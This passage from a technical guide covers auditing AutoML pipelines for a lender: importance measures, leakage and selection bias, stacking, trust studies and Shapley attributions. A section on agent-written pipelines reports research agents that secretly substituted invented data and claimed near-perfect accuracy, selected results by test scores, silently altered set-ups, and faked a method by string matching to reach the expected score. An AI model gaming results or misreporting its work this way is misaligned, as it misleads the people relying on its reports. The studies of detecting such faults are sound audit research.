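Suppose that 20 of the lender's 40 best candidates have deep trees, and so do six of the eight best. The method measures the difference with the Pearson divergence, which is (0.75/0.5 − 1)² × 0.5 + (0.25/0.5 − 1)² × 0.5 = 0.25. A hyperparameter with the same distribution in both groups would have a divergence of 0. The result is weak evidence because there are so few candidates. Eight drawn at random from the 40 would include at least six with deep trees about 12% of the time.

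Another problem arises when the search also chooses the algorithm, because some hyperparameters exist only for some algorithms. Logistic regression, for example, has no tree depth. Baba, Ozaki and Watanabe (2026) prove in *Conditional PED-ANOVA* that in such cases the original method credits the dependent hyperparameter with the effect of the choice that activates it. Tree depth therefore always scores at least as high as the choice between trees and logistic regression, even if every depth works equally well. Their corrected version measures the effect of depth only among candidates that have a depth.

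The usual workarounds can also mislead. Some tools fill in a default value for the missing hyperparameter, but Baba and colleagues found that this can give uninterpretable results. Optuna, a widely used open-source tuning library, by default leaves out any hyperparameter that does not appear with the same range in every candidate. In the lender's search, tree depth would be missing from the chart, and a reader could easily conclude that it did not matter.

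### Dividing up the winner's advantage

A share of the variance doesn't tell the auditor what made the winner better than the software's default settings. Wever, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *HyperSHAP*, divide up the performance itself. In their "ablation" analysis, $\lambda^*$ is the winning configuration, $\lambda^0$ is the default, and the value of a set $S$ of hyperparameters is the score of a mixed configuration:

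$$\nu(S) = \text{Val}(\lambda^* \oplus_S \lambda^0)$$

The mixed configuration takes the winner's values for the hyperparameters in $S$ and the default values for the rest. A hyperparameter's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which one could switch the hyperparameters from their default values to the winner's.

Suppose the default is depth 2 with a learning rate of 0.3, which has a 14% error in the table, and the winner is depth 6 with a learning rate of 0.05, which has a 12% error. Changing the depth first raises the error by 4 points, and changing it second lowers the error by 4, so depth's average credit is 0. Changing the learning rate first raises the error by 2 points, and changing it second lowers the error by 6, so the learning rate gets credit for the whole 2-point improvement. If the default had been depth 2 with a learning rate of 0.05, the winner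 would differ from it only in depth, and depth would get all the credit. A lender that reports such an analysis should therefore say which default it used and why.

A second analysis, "tunability", measures how much the search could have gained by tuning each set of hyperparameters:

$$\nu(S) = \max_{\lambda \in \Lambda}\ \text{Val}(\lambda \oplus_S \lambda^0)$$

Starting from the default's 14% error, tuning either the depth or the learning rate alone gains nothing. Tuning both gains 2 points, so each gets a credit of 1. Depth therefore gets half the credit if the auditor asks which settings were worth tuning, but none if the auditor asks what distinguished this winner, even though both calculations use the same four errors.

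An experiment in *HyperSHAP* on a tuned configuration of a language model shows why the difference matters. The ablation analysis attributed most of the improvement to the initial learning rate. The tunability analysis gave equal importance to the learning rate and the optimizer's momentum, with a negative interaction between them, so tuning the momentum instead could have achieved a similar improvement. The fact that the search tuned the learning rate was therefore not evidence that the task required it.

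Wever and colleagues also use an artificial example to show how variance can mislead. Two hyperparameters each add one point to the score when they have the right value, but one has two possible values and the other has more. If the other has ten, their importances by variance are 0.25 and 0.09, while each has a tunability of 1. If the default is already the best configuration, both tunability values fall to 0, since there is nothing to gain, but the variances don't change. So the lender could change a hyperparameter's importance by variance just by allowing more values for it.

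Another analysis can reveal an optimizer's weaknesses by comparing its result with the best that any of several optimizers found. Wever and colleagues tested it on two optimizers they had deliberately weakened. One tuned each setting separately, and the other could not tune the most important setting. The analysis revealed both faults. An auditor could use it to check a search for similar faults, but would have to run several more searches.

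The exact calculation requires a separate optimization for every subset of hyperparameters, and ten hyperparameters have 1,024 subsets. The auditor can replace the training runs with predictions from the search's statistical model, but that model may be poor if the search was short. Wever and colleagues examined this kind of model in a search of about 6,000 evaluations that used the optimizer SMAC. Its estimates of which hyperparameters mattered most were right early, but its estimates of interactions took many more evaluations to become accurate. After about 60 evaluations, or 1% of the total, it still showed large and unreliable interactions. The lender's search had only 80 candidates, so an auditor should be skeptical of any interactions its model shows.

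*HyperSHAP* covers the hyperparameters of a single algorithm and leaves the choice of algorithm and complete pipelines to future work. It can help explain why the boosted trees have depth six, but not why the search chose boosted trees over logistic regression.

### How the score changes with one setting

An importance score shows that depth matters without showing whether deeper is better. For that, an auditor can use a partial dependence plot, which shows the average predicted error at each value of a hyperparameter:

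$$\hat{c}_S(\lambda_S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat{m}\big(\lambda_S, \lambda_C^{(i)}\big)$$

Here $\lambda_S$ is the value of the setting of interest, $\lambda_C^{(i)}$ is a random combination of the other settings, and $\hat{m}$ is the error predicted by the search's statistical model. To plot predicted error against depth, the auditor sets depth to 2, averages the predictions over, say, 1,000 random combinations of the other settings, and repeats this for depths 3 to 10.

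Once Bayesian optimization finds a promising region, it tries many candidates there and few elsewhere, so the model's predictions for the neglected regions are often poor. The plot gives these predictions the same weight as the good ones. Moosbauer, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Hyperparameter Optimization via Partial Dependence Plots*, found a case where this reversed the conclusion. They tuned a neural network on a dataset named shuttle and plotted its error against the maximum number of units in a layer. The plotted curve rose, suggesting that larger networks did worse on this dataset, but the true curve fell because they did better on average.

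The researchers knew the true curve because their benchmark replaced real training with a random forest fitted to 2,000 earlier results. An auditor has no such curve to compare with. Moosbauer and colleagues suggest adding a confidence band to show the statistical model's uncertainty at each point. They also divide the search space into regions of similar uncertainty and draw a separate plot for the region that contains the winning pipeline.

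On 35 datasets, with 200 evaluations per search, up to six such divisions made the bands 31% to 52% narrower on average, depending on the hyperparameter. The plots also matched the true curves better on average. But in a few artificial tests with very uneven sampling, the bands narrowed while the match got slightly worse, so a narrow band doesn't guarantee a correct curve.

If the auditor only wants to know about the winning pipeline, it may be simpler to skip the statistical model, retrain the pipeline with depths of 4 and 8, and compare the errors on the same folds. But as Hutter and colleagues point out, changing one setting at a time shows only its effect when the winner's other settings stay fixed.

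### Removing and replacing steps

Retraining can also show whether the pipeline needs a particular step. Nikitin, Pinchuk and colleagues (2023), in *Integration of Evolutionary Automated Machine Learning with Structural Sensitivity Analysis*, score each step by deleting it and measuring the quality of what remains. If $Q(P)$ is the quality of the full pipeline and $Q(P_{-i})$ its quality without step $i$, the score is:

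$$S_i = 1 - \frac{Q(P)}{Q(P_{-i})}$$

Suppose the lender's pipeline is 88% accurate. If accuracy falls to 80% without the step that fills in missing incomes, the score is 1 − 0.88/0.80 = −0.10, which means the step is useful. Removing a step that rescales incomes probably makes no difference to boosted trees, so its score is about 0. A positive score means the pipeline does better without the step. The researchers use the same formula to test replacing a step, or removing or replacing a connection between two steps.

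Deleting one step at a time can hide the fact that the pipeline needs at least one of several steps. If two steps both fill in missing incomes, deleting either one changes nothing, so both look unnecessary, but deleting both might crash the pipeline. In a replacement test, a step can look essential because the alternative is bad, or redundant because the alternative is good. Still, both tests work on any pipeline that the auditor can edit and rerun, including one that an agent wrote.

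Nikitin and colleagues built the test into FEDOT, an open-source AutoML system that evolves pipelines by repeatedly changing their structure. Adding the test did not significantly change prediction quality. The search's convergence time fell by an average of 19.5%, but of the 34 datasets, the reduction was statistically significant on only six, and the search took longer on eight.

The researchers' results do not support their other conclusion, that the test made the final pipelines simpler on most datasets. Their evidence is prediction time, which fell on 14 of 35 datasets, rose on 19 and stayed the same on two. They call the approach a way to make pipelines more interpretable, but they did not test whether anyone found the pipelines easier to understand.

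### Tools for viewing the whole search

An auditor who has to compare 80 pipelines may want to look for patterns before testing individual settings or steps. PipelineProfiler, a visual tool, displays the search as a matrix. As Nikitin and colleagues describe it, the rows are pipelines, ordered from best to worst, and each column shows which pipelines contain a particular component. The tool can also merge several pipelines into one diagram that shows which steps they share.

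The auditor might notice that all of the lender's ten best pipelines fill missing incomes with the median. This could mean that the median works well, or only that the search happened to pair it with boosted trees. Deleting or replacing the step would help tell the two explanations apart.

*XAutoML* (Zöller, Titov and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that runs in a programming notebook and shows both the search and the models. It includes a ranked list of candidates, a diagram of each pipeline and a table of the weights in the final ensemble. For a single candidate, users can see its hyperparameter importance, computed with fANOVA, and a small decision tree that serves as a surrogate model. They can also replay the search to see which pipeline structures and hyperparameter values it tried over time. A map of all the candidates helps them judge whether the search was still exploring or had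 settled on one region when it stopped.

The tool works with several AutoML systems because it needs only the models, the search space and a few other details, but it has no access to the optimizer's internal calculations. The replay shows what the software tried, and users have to make what Zöller and colleagues call "an educated guess" about why.

Even so, the replay helped one AutoML researcher find a bug. The researcher was using XAutoML to inspect a search system that was supposed to try longer and longer pipelines, then concentrate on the best ones. In the second half of the replay, the system suddenly favored very short pipelines. The researcher checked the code after the session and found that the bug forced the system to pick the shortest pipeline whenever it returned to earlier ones. The odd behavior was visible in under two minutes, although careful reading of the log would also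 have revealed it. The researcher recognized the fault because they knew how the system should behave, and an outside auditor would need a description of the intended search to do the same.

### Trust and correct reliance

Zöller and colleagues tested XAutoML with 36 people: 16 data scientists, 11 experts in other fields and 9 AutoML researchers. The participants first saw a notebook with the typical output of an AutoML system, which consisted of a text description of the best pipeline, its test loss and a plot of the training loss. They filled in a questionnaire, worked through at least 16 tasks with XAutoML and then answered the same questions again. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), their average answers changed as follows:

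| Statement, in short | After the notebook | After XAutoML |
|---|---|---|
| I have enough information to decide whether to use the model | 2.43 | 4.26 |
| I would trust a model built by AutoML | 2.77 | 4.00 |
| I understand what the model does | 3.03 | 4.34 |
| I have an idea of what happened during the search | 2.74 | 3.71 |

Participants solved 96% of the tasks, so they could evidently read the displays. Their ratings for understanding the search improved least, rising only from 2.84 to 3.37 among experts in other fields.

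These figures probably overstate the tool's effect. Everyone rated the notebook first and XAutoML second, so some of the gain may come from spending longer with the same data, or from guessing what the researchers hoped to hear. One of the researchers led each session, and recruitment had started with their own colleagues and contacts. Zöller and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not compare XAutoML with another visual tool, so a simpler set of charts might have done as well.

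A larger problem is that people can be wrong about how well they understand a model. Before using XAutoML, participants with less machine learning skill were more likely to say they understood what the model did (the correlation between skill and claimed understanding was −0.33). When the researchers asked these participants to explain it, they restated the goal of the task. The rise from 3.03 to 4.34 on the questionnaire therefore doesn't show whether participants gained real understanding or just this kind of confidence.

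An earlier set of three studies controlled the order better. Drozdal, Dass and colleagues (2020), in *Trust in AutoML*, began by asking four graduate students to think aloud while they used four commercial AutoML products. All four said they did not understand the processes the tools used. In the second study, 20 students reviewed screenshots of an AutoML run whose models were meant to approve or reject loans. Each student saw two versions in random order: a basic one, and one that added either charts of the input data or a diagram of how the software constructed new features.

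Average trust was 3.2 out of 5 for the basic version and 4.1 for the version with an addition. With the basic version, 17 of the 20 students said they would not deploy any of the models. With the addition, 16 said they would deploy one. The models were the same in both versions, so their quality cannot explain the change. The study measured willingness to deploy and not whether deployment was a good idea, so its results don't show whether the addition corrected an unjustified suspicion of good loan models or persuaded most of the group to approve bad ones.

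In the third study, the same students ranked 27 pieces of information by their importance for trust. They put measures of the model's performance first and information about how the software had tuned the hyperparameters last. Participants in the XAutoML project also put performance at the top of a similar list, and only the AutoML researchers showed much interest in how the search had chosen its pipelines and settings. The information people want before they trust a model may therefore leave out most of what an auditor needs to know about the search.

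An auditor should care about correct reliance, which means accepting sound models and rejecting faulty ones. In the XAutoML study, most of the experts in other fields quickly rejected the search's top-ranked model after looking at its performance and the surrogate tree. This hints at correct reliance, but the questionnaire didn't measure whether they were right to reject the model. To find out, researchers would have to mix sound pipelines with ones containing a planted fault, such as data leakage.

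Suppose reviewers see ten sound pipelines and ten faulty ones. Without a tool, they accept five of each, making ten correct decisions out of 20. With the tool, they accept eight of each. Acceptance rises from 50% to 80%, but they still make ten correct decisions out of 20, with eight correct acceptances and two correct rejections.

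## Checking the reported score and the code behind it

According to the search record, candidate 17 got 12.0% of the loans wrong in cross-validation. That error rate may be too low even if the software calculated it correctly, because the search chose candidate 17 for having the lowest error rate. Information about the held-out loans may also have reached the model during training. If an agent wrote the pipeline, the code that computes the error rate may be wrong.

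### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose a search tries 1,000 candidates that are all equally good. Each would be right about 85% of new applicants, and the software scores each one on 1,000 loans. Such a score varies by chance, with a standard error of:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{1000}} \approx 0.011$$

Some candidates will score 0.84 and others 0.86. If their chance errors are independent, the best of the 1,000 will on average score 0.887, about 3.24 standard errors above the mean. Because of this selection bias, the lender would report an accuracy of 88.7% and get 85% in use, even if nobody made a mistake.

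Real candidates inflate the score less than this because the software scores them on the same loans, and they tend to fail on the same ones, such as a loan whose borrower unexpectedly loses a job a month later. If the errors of any two candidates have a correlation of $\rho$, the expected inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.8, the winner would score about 0.866 instead of 0.887. The inflation is also smaller when one candidate is clearly better than the rest, since luck then has little effect on which one wins.

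The same arithmetic gives the lender a rough upper limit of 0.9 percentage points on how much too low the winner's error would look, assuming 80 equally good candidates, 8,000 loans and independent errors. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, it would look 0.4 points too low, so the true error might be 12.4%. Using more loans helps more than trying fewer candidates. Four times as many loans would halve this gap, while cutting 1,000 candidates to 500 would reduce it by only about 6%.

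Building an ensemble adds another round of selection, because the software picks the weights that do best on the held-out predictions. Purucker and Beel (2023) point out in *CMA-ES for Post Hoc Ensembling in AutoML* that the first version of auto-sklearn does this on a held-out third of the training data, which can be too few rows to avoid overfitting. AutoGluon can use repeated cross-validation instead, so every row contributes.

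The usual remedy is a test set that is not used to make any choice. The winner's error on the lender's 2,000 test loans has no selection bias but has a standard error of about 0.7 points. A test set of this size could reveal a large drop, like the fall from 0.820 to 0.757 in AutoGluon's census run, but not a difference of 0.4 points.

A test set also stops giving a fair estimate of error once somebody uses it to choose a model. If the lender runs five searches, scores each winner on the test loans and reports the best, the reported error could again be about 0.8 points too low. Software settings can cause a worse version of this. AutoGluon's training command accepts a second table as "tuning data", and when the software uses folds or stacking, it trains models on that table too. The documentation warns users not to supply their test data there.

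A lender with too few loans to set 2,000 aside can use nested validation. It splits the table into, say, five parts and runs the whole search, including the inner cross-validation and the ensemble selection, on four of them. It scores the winner on the fifth part, repeats the search and scoring until each part has been the test set once, and averages the five scores. Each loan is scored by a model whose search did not use it.

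Nested validation takes five searches instead of one. The five winners may differ, so their average score describes how good the models from this kind of search tend to be, not how good candidate 17 is. Nested validation also can't correct for choices a person made outside the search. If the analyst dropped a column because earlier models did better without it, all five searches benefit from a choice made using the outcomes of the loans they are tested on.

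### Leaks through preparation and repeated rows

Many preparation steps rely on values computed from the data, such as the median income used to fill in missing incomes. If the software computes that median from all 10,000 loans before splitting the table into training and test sets, the training data will contain some information about the test loans, though the effect is tiny for a median.

Processing the data before splitting off the test set can inflate the test score substantially if the processing uses the outcomes. For example, software commonly converts an occupation to a number by replacing it with the share of people in that occupation who defaulted. If the table has only one beekeeper and the software computes these shares before the split, the beekeeper's occupation becomes 1 after a default and 0 otherwise, so the outcome is now one of the inputs. A model can then be right about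 every rare occupation in the test set but have no such information when a new beekeeper applies. Choosing columns before the split has a similar effect. If the analyst keeps the 20 columns out of 5,000 that correlate best with default, some will have been chosen because of coincidences in the test loans.

To prevent this, the software has to refit every preparation step on the training part of each split. It can refit only the steps inside the pipeline, so an auditor should look first at any script that the lender ran before the search.

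Repeated rows cause leakage even when the preparation is correct. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 test loans are copies of training loans. A model that has memorized its training data gets all 200 right. If it gets 85% of the other 1,800 right, it scores 86.5%. Exact copies are easy to find, but one customer with three loans is harder to notice. The model may identify the customer from postcode, occupation and income, and predict the same outcome as for an earlier loan.

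The lender can prevent this by keeping all of a customer's loans in the same fold. AutoGluon has an experimental option for doing so, but its developers advise against using it except in very specific situations. H2O lets users supply a column that assigns each row to a fold. The base models of a stack must use matching folds, according to H2O's guide *Stacked Ensembles*. If most of the lender's applicants are returning customers, splitting by date is closer to real use, because the model can then learn from a customer's earlier loans but not from later ones.

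An auditor can test for some of these leaks by randomly shuffling the column of outcomes and rerunning the winning pipeline, including data preparation. Nothing can predict shuffled outcomes, so the AUC on held-out loans should be close to 0.5. If it is 0.6, the held-out outcomes are probably reaching the model. The test would detect the leak in the beekeeper example but not the one from the repeated customer, because shuffling gives that customer's three loans unrelated outcomes. It would also miss a leak from a column that the bank fills in only after a default, because that column no longer matches the shuffled outcomes.

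### Leaks through stacking

Out-of-fold prediction stops a base model from predicting loans it trained on, but a stack can still leak. Suppose, as an extreme example, that 10 of 100 loans defaulted and each loan is in its own fold. The base model ignores all inputs and predicts the default rate among its 99 training loans. Those 99 include nine defaults if the held-out loan defaulted and ten if it was repaid, so the model predicts 9.1% for each defaulted loan and 10.1% for each repaid one.

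A meta-model can learn that any prediction below 9.6% means default. This rule is right for all 100 loans, and cross-validating the meta-model doesn't expose the problem, because a rule learned from 99 of the loans also works for the hundredth. But the base model's copies predict 10% on average for a new applicant, so the meta-model predicts that every new applicant will repay. The leak is much weaker with eight large folds, but a complex upper-layer model can exploit more of what remains.

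AutoGluon 1.0 introduced dynamic stacking, a test for stacked overfitting. A competitor's log in the Korean blog post *악성 URL 분류 AI 경진대회 2* shows how it works. Before the main training run, AutoGluon uses up to a quarter of the time budget to train copies of itself on part of the data and score them on the rest. If a stacked model beats the simpler ones on the internal scores but loses its lead on the held-out rows, AutoGluon turns stacking off for the main run.

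The basic training command leaves this test off unless a preset or the user turns it on, so an auditor should check the log to see whether it ran. Passing the test is also limited evidence of no overfitting when the table is small. In the October census run, the trial stack used 888 of the 1,000 rows, which left 112 to test on. Accuracy measured on 112 rows has a standard error of about three percentage points, so mild overfitting would probably go unnoticed.

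### Faults in pipelines that agents write

An agent can make all of these mistakes in code that nobody has used before. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems that carry out entire machine learning studies, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They looked for four faults: choosing easy test datasets, leaking test data into training, reporting only the more flattering metric, and selecting results by their test scores. They invented a task the language models could not have encountered before, classifying sequences of colored shapes by a hidden rule.

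To detect leakage, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A program that uses the supplied data and doesn't train on the test set can then score no more than about 80% or 70%. In 40 runs, they found no program that trained on the test data. However, The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies of 100% in three runs and 97% in another. It had replaced the supplied data with a smaller or invented dataset, and its write-ups sometimes left this out. A lender could run the same check by flipping some outcomes in a copy of its test loans before an agent starts work.

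The clearest fault was that the systems selected experiments by their test scores. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments, ranked from best to worst, and reversed only the order of their test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. After the change, the share of cases in which The AI Scientist v2 chose the top-ranked experiment fell from 82% to 31.5%, and the share in which it chose the bottom-ranked one rose from 0% to 49%. Agent Laboratory's choice of the top-ranked experiment fell from 78.5% to 43.5%.

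In both systems, the component that picks the best experiment receives the test scores. The language models studied are now old, but a newer one in the same software would still receive those scores. Keeping the test outcomes where the agent can't read them is a more reliable fix than using a newer model.

Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system picked metrics to make its results look better, although the order of the metrics in the instructions affected the choice. In the dataset test, Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four datasets on the list. The AI Scientist v2 chose from the easiest group 47% of the time when it had access to earlier best scores, and 18% when it did not.

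They then tested whether a language model could detect the faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of them faulty. When a fault was rare, they inserted it by hand and changed the logs to match. The detector, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, read either the finished paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

| Fault | Found from the paper alone | False alarms | Found with logs and code | False alarms |
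|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test datasets | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused metric | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

Given only the paper, the detector did about as well as chance. Adding logs and code made it useful, but its false-alarm rate of 30% matters more when most projects are sound. If 100 of 1,000 projects were faulty, the detector would flag about 78 of those and 270 of the 900 sound ones, so more than three-quarters of its flags would be wrong.

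### What automated auditors caught in 2026

In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) tested CrossAudit, a tool that runs scripted checks and then has a language model read the work. Dong built scientific reports and data tables, inserted faults into half of them, and counted what each part of the tool flagged.

| Items | Flagged by scripts | Flagged by the language model |
|---|---|---|
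| 49 reports that disagreed with their own log or results file | 49 | No separate figure, as the model also read the scripts' findings |
| 25 reports with the same wrong number in every file | 0 | 23 |
| 74 correct reports | 0 | 12 |
| 140 data tables with an inserted fault | 92 | 65 |
| 140 clean data tables | 0 | 4 |

A script can confirm that the lender's 12.0% matches the log, but it can't detect an error in the log itself. The language model usually caught such errors by working out the result from the code. Rerunning the program is the more direct test. It missed only four of the 74 faulty reports, because their numbers were so close to zero that the change fell within the tolerance.

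The scripts and the model found different faults in the data tables, and together they flagged 112 of the 140. The model found mixed units and swapped columns that the scripts had missed, but it flagged none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows and none of the 20 in which Dong had shuffled the target column. An auditor who relies on a language model to find customers listed more than once will probably miss them.

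Detection was much worse on ordinary code. Dong collected 110 faulty programs that had passed their visible tests and failed hidden ones. A single reading by the language model caught 10.7% of them. Eight readings together caught 30.0% but also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs. These were hard cases, because programs with obvious faults had already failed the visible tests. In the first round of tests, 57 faulty programs went unflagged. Two language models judged that for 44 of these, the specification did not make clear what the program should do.

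Small changes to the instructions greatly changed the results. In a separate test on scientific code, the auditor first flagged 87.7% of the faulty programs and 68.7% of the correct ones. When Dong rewrote the task to focus on the step the program was meant to perform, these figures fell to 72.8% and 36.0%. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate and the instructions that produced it.

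Apparent false alarms need checking too. When Dong read the 12 flags on reports meant to be correct, eight pointed to real mistakes Dong had made in preparing them. A lender's own pipeline could give quite different results, because Dong helped create CrossAudit, the test items were small, and language models did all the rating.

Agents also take shortcuts that still produce a plausible score. In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce published experiments under ABE-Ralph, a system that records the required method, data and metrics before the agent starts and checks the work against them afterwards. The system found shortcuts in 17 of 30 runs. In 16 the agent stopped before finishing the experiments, in six it changed the set-up without saying so, and in five it replaced the method. One agent couldn't get a text generator to work, so it looked up matching strings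 instead and still got the expected score.

ABE-Ralph compares a reproduction's numbers with the published ones, checks the meaning of the code and logs against the protocol, and compares the code's structure with the intended method. Removing the numerical comparison lowered the reproductions' average quality score by only 0.7 points from 44.2, while removing the check on meaning lowered it by 5.5. That fits the string-matching case, where the numbers looked right. But the quality score doesn't measure how many faults the checks caught. Runs also counted as clean if they passed these same checks, so the figure of 17 leaves out anything the checks missed.

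*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared an automated auditor with people. Four agents each tried to reproduce a result from each of 100 machine learning papers, and the auditor, Claude Sonnet 5, graded the runs. It treated each agent's final report as unproven, traced each number to the run that produced it, and recomputed scores from saved outputs when necessary. The agents claimed 128 successes, and the auditor confirmed 73 runs. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes and had 10 runs confirmed, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and had 27 confirmed.

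Three people also graded the runs, without seeing the auditor's scores. The auditor agreed with them on which runs had succeeded at an F1 of 0.82, a measure that combines missed successes and false ones. If the people had also confirmed 73 runs, both would have confirmed about 60, and each would have confirmed about 13 that the other rejected. Only one person graded each run, so it isn't clear how often two people would have disagreed.

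*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026; a different Dong) describes a similar audit that a conference used on real submissions, checking 133 tables and figures from 36 papers. One agent examined each result for up to 30 minutes, a second reviewed its findings, and people approved any request to the authors. The audit raised 20 issues in ten papers, including 14 that involved missing code, but the number of faults it missed is unknown.

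Whether the code ran was a poor indicator of whether it needed correcting. Of the 85 results that the agents could not regenerate, 68 required no action from the authors. Many of these had not been regenerated because the full computation would have taken too long. Of the 48 results that the agents did regenerate, three needed a correction or an explanation. The audits were also inconsistent. In three repeat audits of the same 39 results, all from the papers with issues, the agents flagged 22, 25 and 21 results for action.

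Agents could miss a problem by following the authors' instructions. One paper's checklist said to assemble a table from saved results, and all three agents that had the checklist did so without rerunning the experiments. An agent with a blank checklist traced the numbers further back and found that the code used a different threshold from the one in the paper. An auditor should likewise not rely only on the scripts the lender recommends. People also corrected the agents. A reviewer withdrew one complaint about missing code after finding the calculation elsewhere in the files.

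### Whether another vendor's model is a better auditor

If the lender audits the code with the same language model that wrote it, the audit may miss the same kind of leak that the model missed when writing the pipeline, and would then add little. Two auditors that each miss 20 of 100 faults would together miss four if their misses were independent, but all 20 if they missed the same ones.

Dong and Chen (2026) review the evidence for this worry in *CrossAudit*. Language models tend to rate their own writing above others' writing, and experiments suggest that they do so partly because they recognize it. But later studies found that much of this preference reflected real differences in quality, and that only about half of the significant cases remained when researchers repeated the tests with the author's identity hidden. Preferring one's own writing is also different from being unable to find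 one's own errors, and Dong and Chen call shared blind spots a conjecture.

As a precaution, they use an auditor from another vendor and show it only the finished files, without the author model's prompts or reasoning. Scripted checks run first, and no language model can overrule a failure. If the two models still disagree after three rounds, a person decides. The user tells the tool which vendor's model it is running, so an outside auditor can't confirm the vendor from the record alone.

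There is little evidence so far that changing vendors helps. Dong and Chen tried a Claude model and GPT-5.1 on 30 small work reports with 43 planted defects. GPT-5.1 found 41 of the defects by the looser scoring rule and Claude found 38, but GPT-5.1 also blocked all ten clean reports, while Claude blocked none. One rule required every number to have a source, and GPT-5.1 applied it more literally than intended. The trial was flawed because the answer key was public by mistake. It also could not test for shared blind spots, since a script had written all the reports.

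Dong's larger study did include code by a Claude model, with auditors from the same vendor and another. After eight readings, a stronger Claude model caught 26.4 percentage points fewer of the faulty programs than the other vendor's model, but it also flagged fewer of the correct ones (3.3% against 16.0%). When Dong counted every criticism as a flag, including minor ones, the Claude model caught more of the faulty programs (59.1% against 34.5%) and raised more false alarms. The Claude model may therefore have caught fewer under the first count because it was more reluctant to block a program, not because it failed to detect the faults.

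The small Claude model that wrote the code did worse than the other vendor's model at auditing scientific programs. But it also flagged 67 of the 140 clean data tables, which it had not written, so it may simply be a weak auditor. A fair test would have models from two vendors each write half of the code and audit all of it at equal false-alarm rates. If models have the same blind spots when auditing as when writing, each should miss more faults in its own half.

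Using another vendor's model is still a reasonable precaution when it costs no more. But it can't remove errors that both models learned from the same public code, and fitting data preparation steps before splitting the data may well be one such error. Scripts are better suited to catching these errors. While preparing a later study, Dong and Chen told an auditing model to convert units before comparing numbers. It quoted the right conversion factor but got the multiplication wrong, with errors up to 20 times as large as the difference it was checking.

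### An order for the checks

An auditor can start with the tests that need no training and leave the most expensive for last:

1. Count the candidates, searches and ensembles that the lender compared, and estimate how much selection could have inflated the score. Ask how often anybody looked at the test scores.
2. Confirm that the test loans did not also serve as tuning data, and that an agent could not read their outcomes.
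3. Run a script that looks for copied rows and for customers who appear in both the training and the test data. Ask when the bank fills in each column, and question any that it completes after the loan decision.
4. Recompute the score from the stored predictions with a separate script, and match every reported number to the log.
5. Have a language model, preferably from another vendor, read the code and logs several times. Confirm each flag with a script or by hand, and don't treat an absence of flags as proof that the code is sound.
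6. Shuffle the outcomes and run the winning pipeline once more.
7. Rebuild the winner from the original data, with all preparation inside the splits and each customer in a single fold. Compare the new score with the reported one.
8. Score the model on loans whose outcomes became known after the search ended. This takes little computing, but the lender may have to wait months for enough defaults.
9. Repeat the whole search with nested validation if there is no untouched test set and the lender can't wait for new outcomes.

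If an early check finds a serious leak, the lender should fix it before running the later checks, because the search may choose a different model once the leak is gone.

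## Attributing a stacked ensemble's prediction to its inputs

A lender can use attributions, usually Shapley values, to tell a rejected applicant what counted against them. Calculating these is routine for a single small model, but for a stacked ensemble the lender has to choose between slow methods that treat the whole stack as one function and a fast method that works through it layer by layer but can divide the predicted risk wrongly among the inputs.

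### Shapley values and baseline data

Suppose a model predicts default from debt and income alone. An applicant has a predicted risk of 30%, and a baseline applicant with less debt and more income has 10%. The model predicts 22% for the applicant's debt with the baseline's income, and 12% for the baseline's debt with the applicant's income. Starting from the baseline, switching to the applicant's debt first adds 12 percentage points, and then switching to the applicant's income adds 8. In the other order, income adds 2 points and debt adds 18. As with hyperparameters, the Shapley values are the averages over both orders, which are 15 points for debt and 5 for income.

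With $m$ inputs there are $m!$ orders, and the Shapley value of input $i$ is:

$$\phi_i(f, x, b) = \frac{1}{m!}\sum_{P}\Big(f\big(\chi^{S_P \cup \{i\}}\big) - f\big(\chi^{S_P}\big)\Big)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ the applicant and $b$ the baseline applicant. $P$ ranges over all orders of the inputs, and $S_P$ is the set of inputs that come before $i$ in the order $P$. The row $\chi^S$ has the applicant's values for the inputs in $S$ and the baseline's values for the rest. The attributions always add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, which is 20 points in the example. Their usual name in software is SHAP values.

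A lender would normally compare the applicant with many baseline rows. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, show that the attributions should be computed against each baseline row separately and then averaged. Using one average row as the baseline is quicker but in general gives the right answer only for linear models. Suppose a model predicts a 40% risk for debts above $20,000 and 10% otherwise, and the two baseline applicants owe nothing and $50,000. For an applicant who owes $30,000, debt contributes 30 percentage points relative to the baseline applicant with no debt and nothing relative to the other, for an average of 15. If the baseline were instead the average debt of $25,000, debt would contribute nothing, because the model predicts a 40% risk there too.

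With any single baseline, an input that equals its baseline value gets no credit, even when it matters to the prediction. Chen and colleagues showed this with an image classifier. When the baseline was an all-black image, black pixels got little credit even if the picture showed a black object. They got much more when the baselines were 1,000 random training images. Similarly, if a lender used a row of zeros as its baseline, the attributions could never show applicants that having no savings counted against them.

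The choice of baseline data also changes what the attributions mean. Chen and colleagues explained a 74-year-old man's predicted risk of dying within 15 years. When the baseline was the general population, his age and sex accounted for much of the predicted risk. When the baseline was other older men, his sex no longer mattered, his age mattered less and his physical activity mattered much more. They recommend grouping people by traits they cannot change, such as age and sex, and drawing the baseline rows from the person's own group. In their tests, about 1,000 baseline rows gave consistent results.

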